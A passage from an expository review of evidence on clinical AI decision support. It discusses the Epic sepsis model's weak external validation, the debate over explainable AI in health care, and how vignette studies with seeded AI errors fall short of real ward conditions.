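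The test would also have to be large, since trials large enough to measure average accuracy can easily be too small to measure how often doctors catch wrong advice. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in how often doctors follow wrong advice takes about 360 decisions on wrong advice in each group, and more if each doctor contributes several. Spitzer's step-by-step group made only about 100 such decisions, and the CORA study had 48 in which a physician who was right faced a wrong answer.

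### The Epic sepsis model

In one prominent case, researchers found a serious fault in a sepsis predictor without using explanations. The predictor came from Epic, which sells electronic record systems, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

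When one patient developed sepsis and another did not, the model gave the sepsis patient the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alarm threshold the researchers used, the model raised alarms in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight patients with an alarm had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Changing the threshold would reduce either missed cases or false alarms while increasing the other, but it would not improve the 63% figure, which does not depend on a threshold.

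Explanations of individual alarms would probably not have revealed this. A message citing a fast heart rate and raised lactate could be accurate, medically sensible and even faithful, and the doctor would still not know that most such alarms were false. The 1,709 missed patients had no alarms, so their doctors would have received no explanations.

A ranking of the whole model's inputs might have provided a useful lead, as in the example of a safety case that checked for blood-culture orders. The news organization STAT reported in 2021 that the Epic model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which can likewise indicate that a doctor already suspects sepsis. In 2024, another Michigan group found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered a blood culture. The researchers still needed patient outcomes and the times of the orders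 to establish this.

### False hope and the replies

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued from problems like these that current explanation methods cannot reliably reassure doctors or patients about an individual decision. With a heat map, as with the Norwegian team's risk graph, doctors have to guess what the model responded to, and people tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. The explanation also only approximates the model, so a doctor who finds an explanation odd can't tell whether the fault is in the decision or the explanation.

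They recommended thoroughly validating the system's performance instead, ideally on patients from other hospitals. They still thought explanations were useful for developers and auditors who look for patterns across many cases. The Epic case fits their advice on validation, and the trial with biased models supports their point about interpretation.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) similarly favors verification over explanation. It cites the 9.1-point loss in Jabbour's trial among the evidence that explanations can be counterproductive. But the loss was 11.3 points without explanations, so the heat maps failed to prevent most of the harm, and the trial doesn't show that they added to it.

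Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that an approximate explanation can still make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Spitzer's trial gives some support to the claim about accuracy. The claim about justification is harder to accept without a condition. Repeating an agent's plausible reason to a patient or colleague makes a doctor's decision sound better justified, but it improves the justification only if she has checked that the reason is true and sufficient.

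The disagreement is partly about what doctors use explanations for. The objection from Ghassemi and colleagues is persuasive if an explanation is supposed to certify that the agent decided properly, but much weaker if the explanation directs a doctor to a fact she can check herself, such as the date of a blood test.

### From vignettes to hospital wards

Almost all these trials used written cases or simulations, and in several the researchers chose how often the system would be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. A hospital would probably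 stop using a system that was wrong so often. Rarer errors would mislead doctors less often, but doctors might also stop looking for them.

Participants also work under unusual conditions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students viewed X-rays one at a time on their own devices, and were less accurate than expected. A doctor on a ward has better screens and can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, all of which could expose a mistake. She may also have less time and more interruptions.

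Some researchers have made their simulations more realistic. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of 228 trials after seeing the AI's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians questioned a simulated patient by voice while an AI offered suggestions. Such studies can show how advice affects a consultation, but not whether patients recover.

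A session of an hour or two also cannot show whether doctors learn an agent's weaknesses over months of use. Seeing patients' outcomes might help them learn, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives reason for doubt. In its two experiments, physicians saw an AI incorrectly classify patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment, then saw which patients recovered. Most did not realize from the recoveries that the classification was wrong, even when the treatment had no effect on anyone.

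Vignettes also carry no legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this might accept AI advice about a real patient that she would reject in an experiment.
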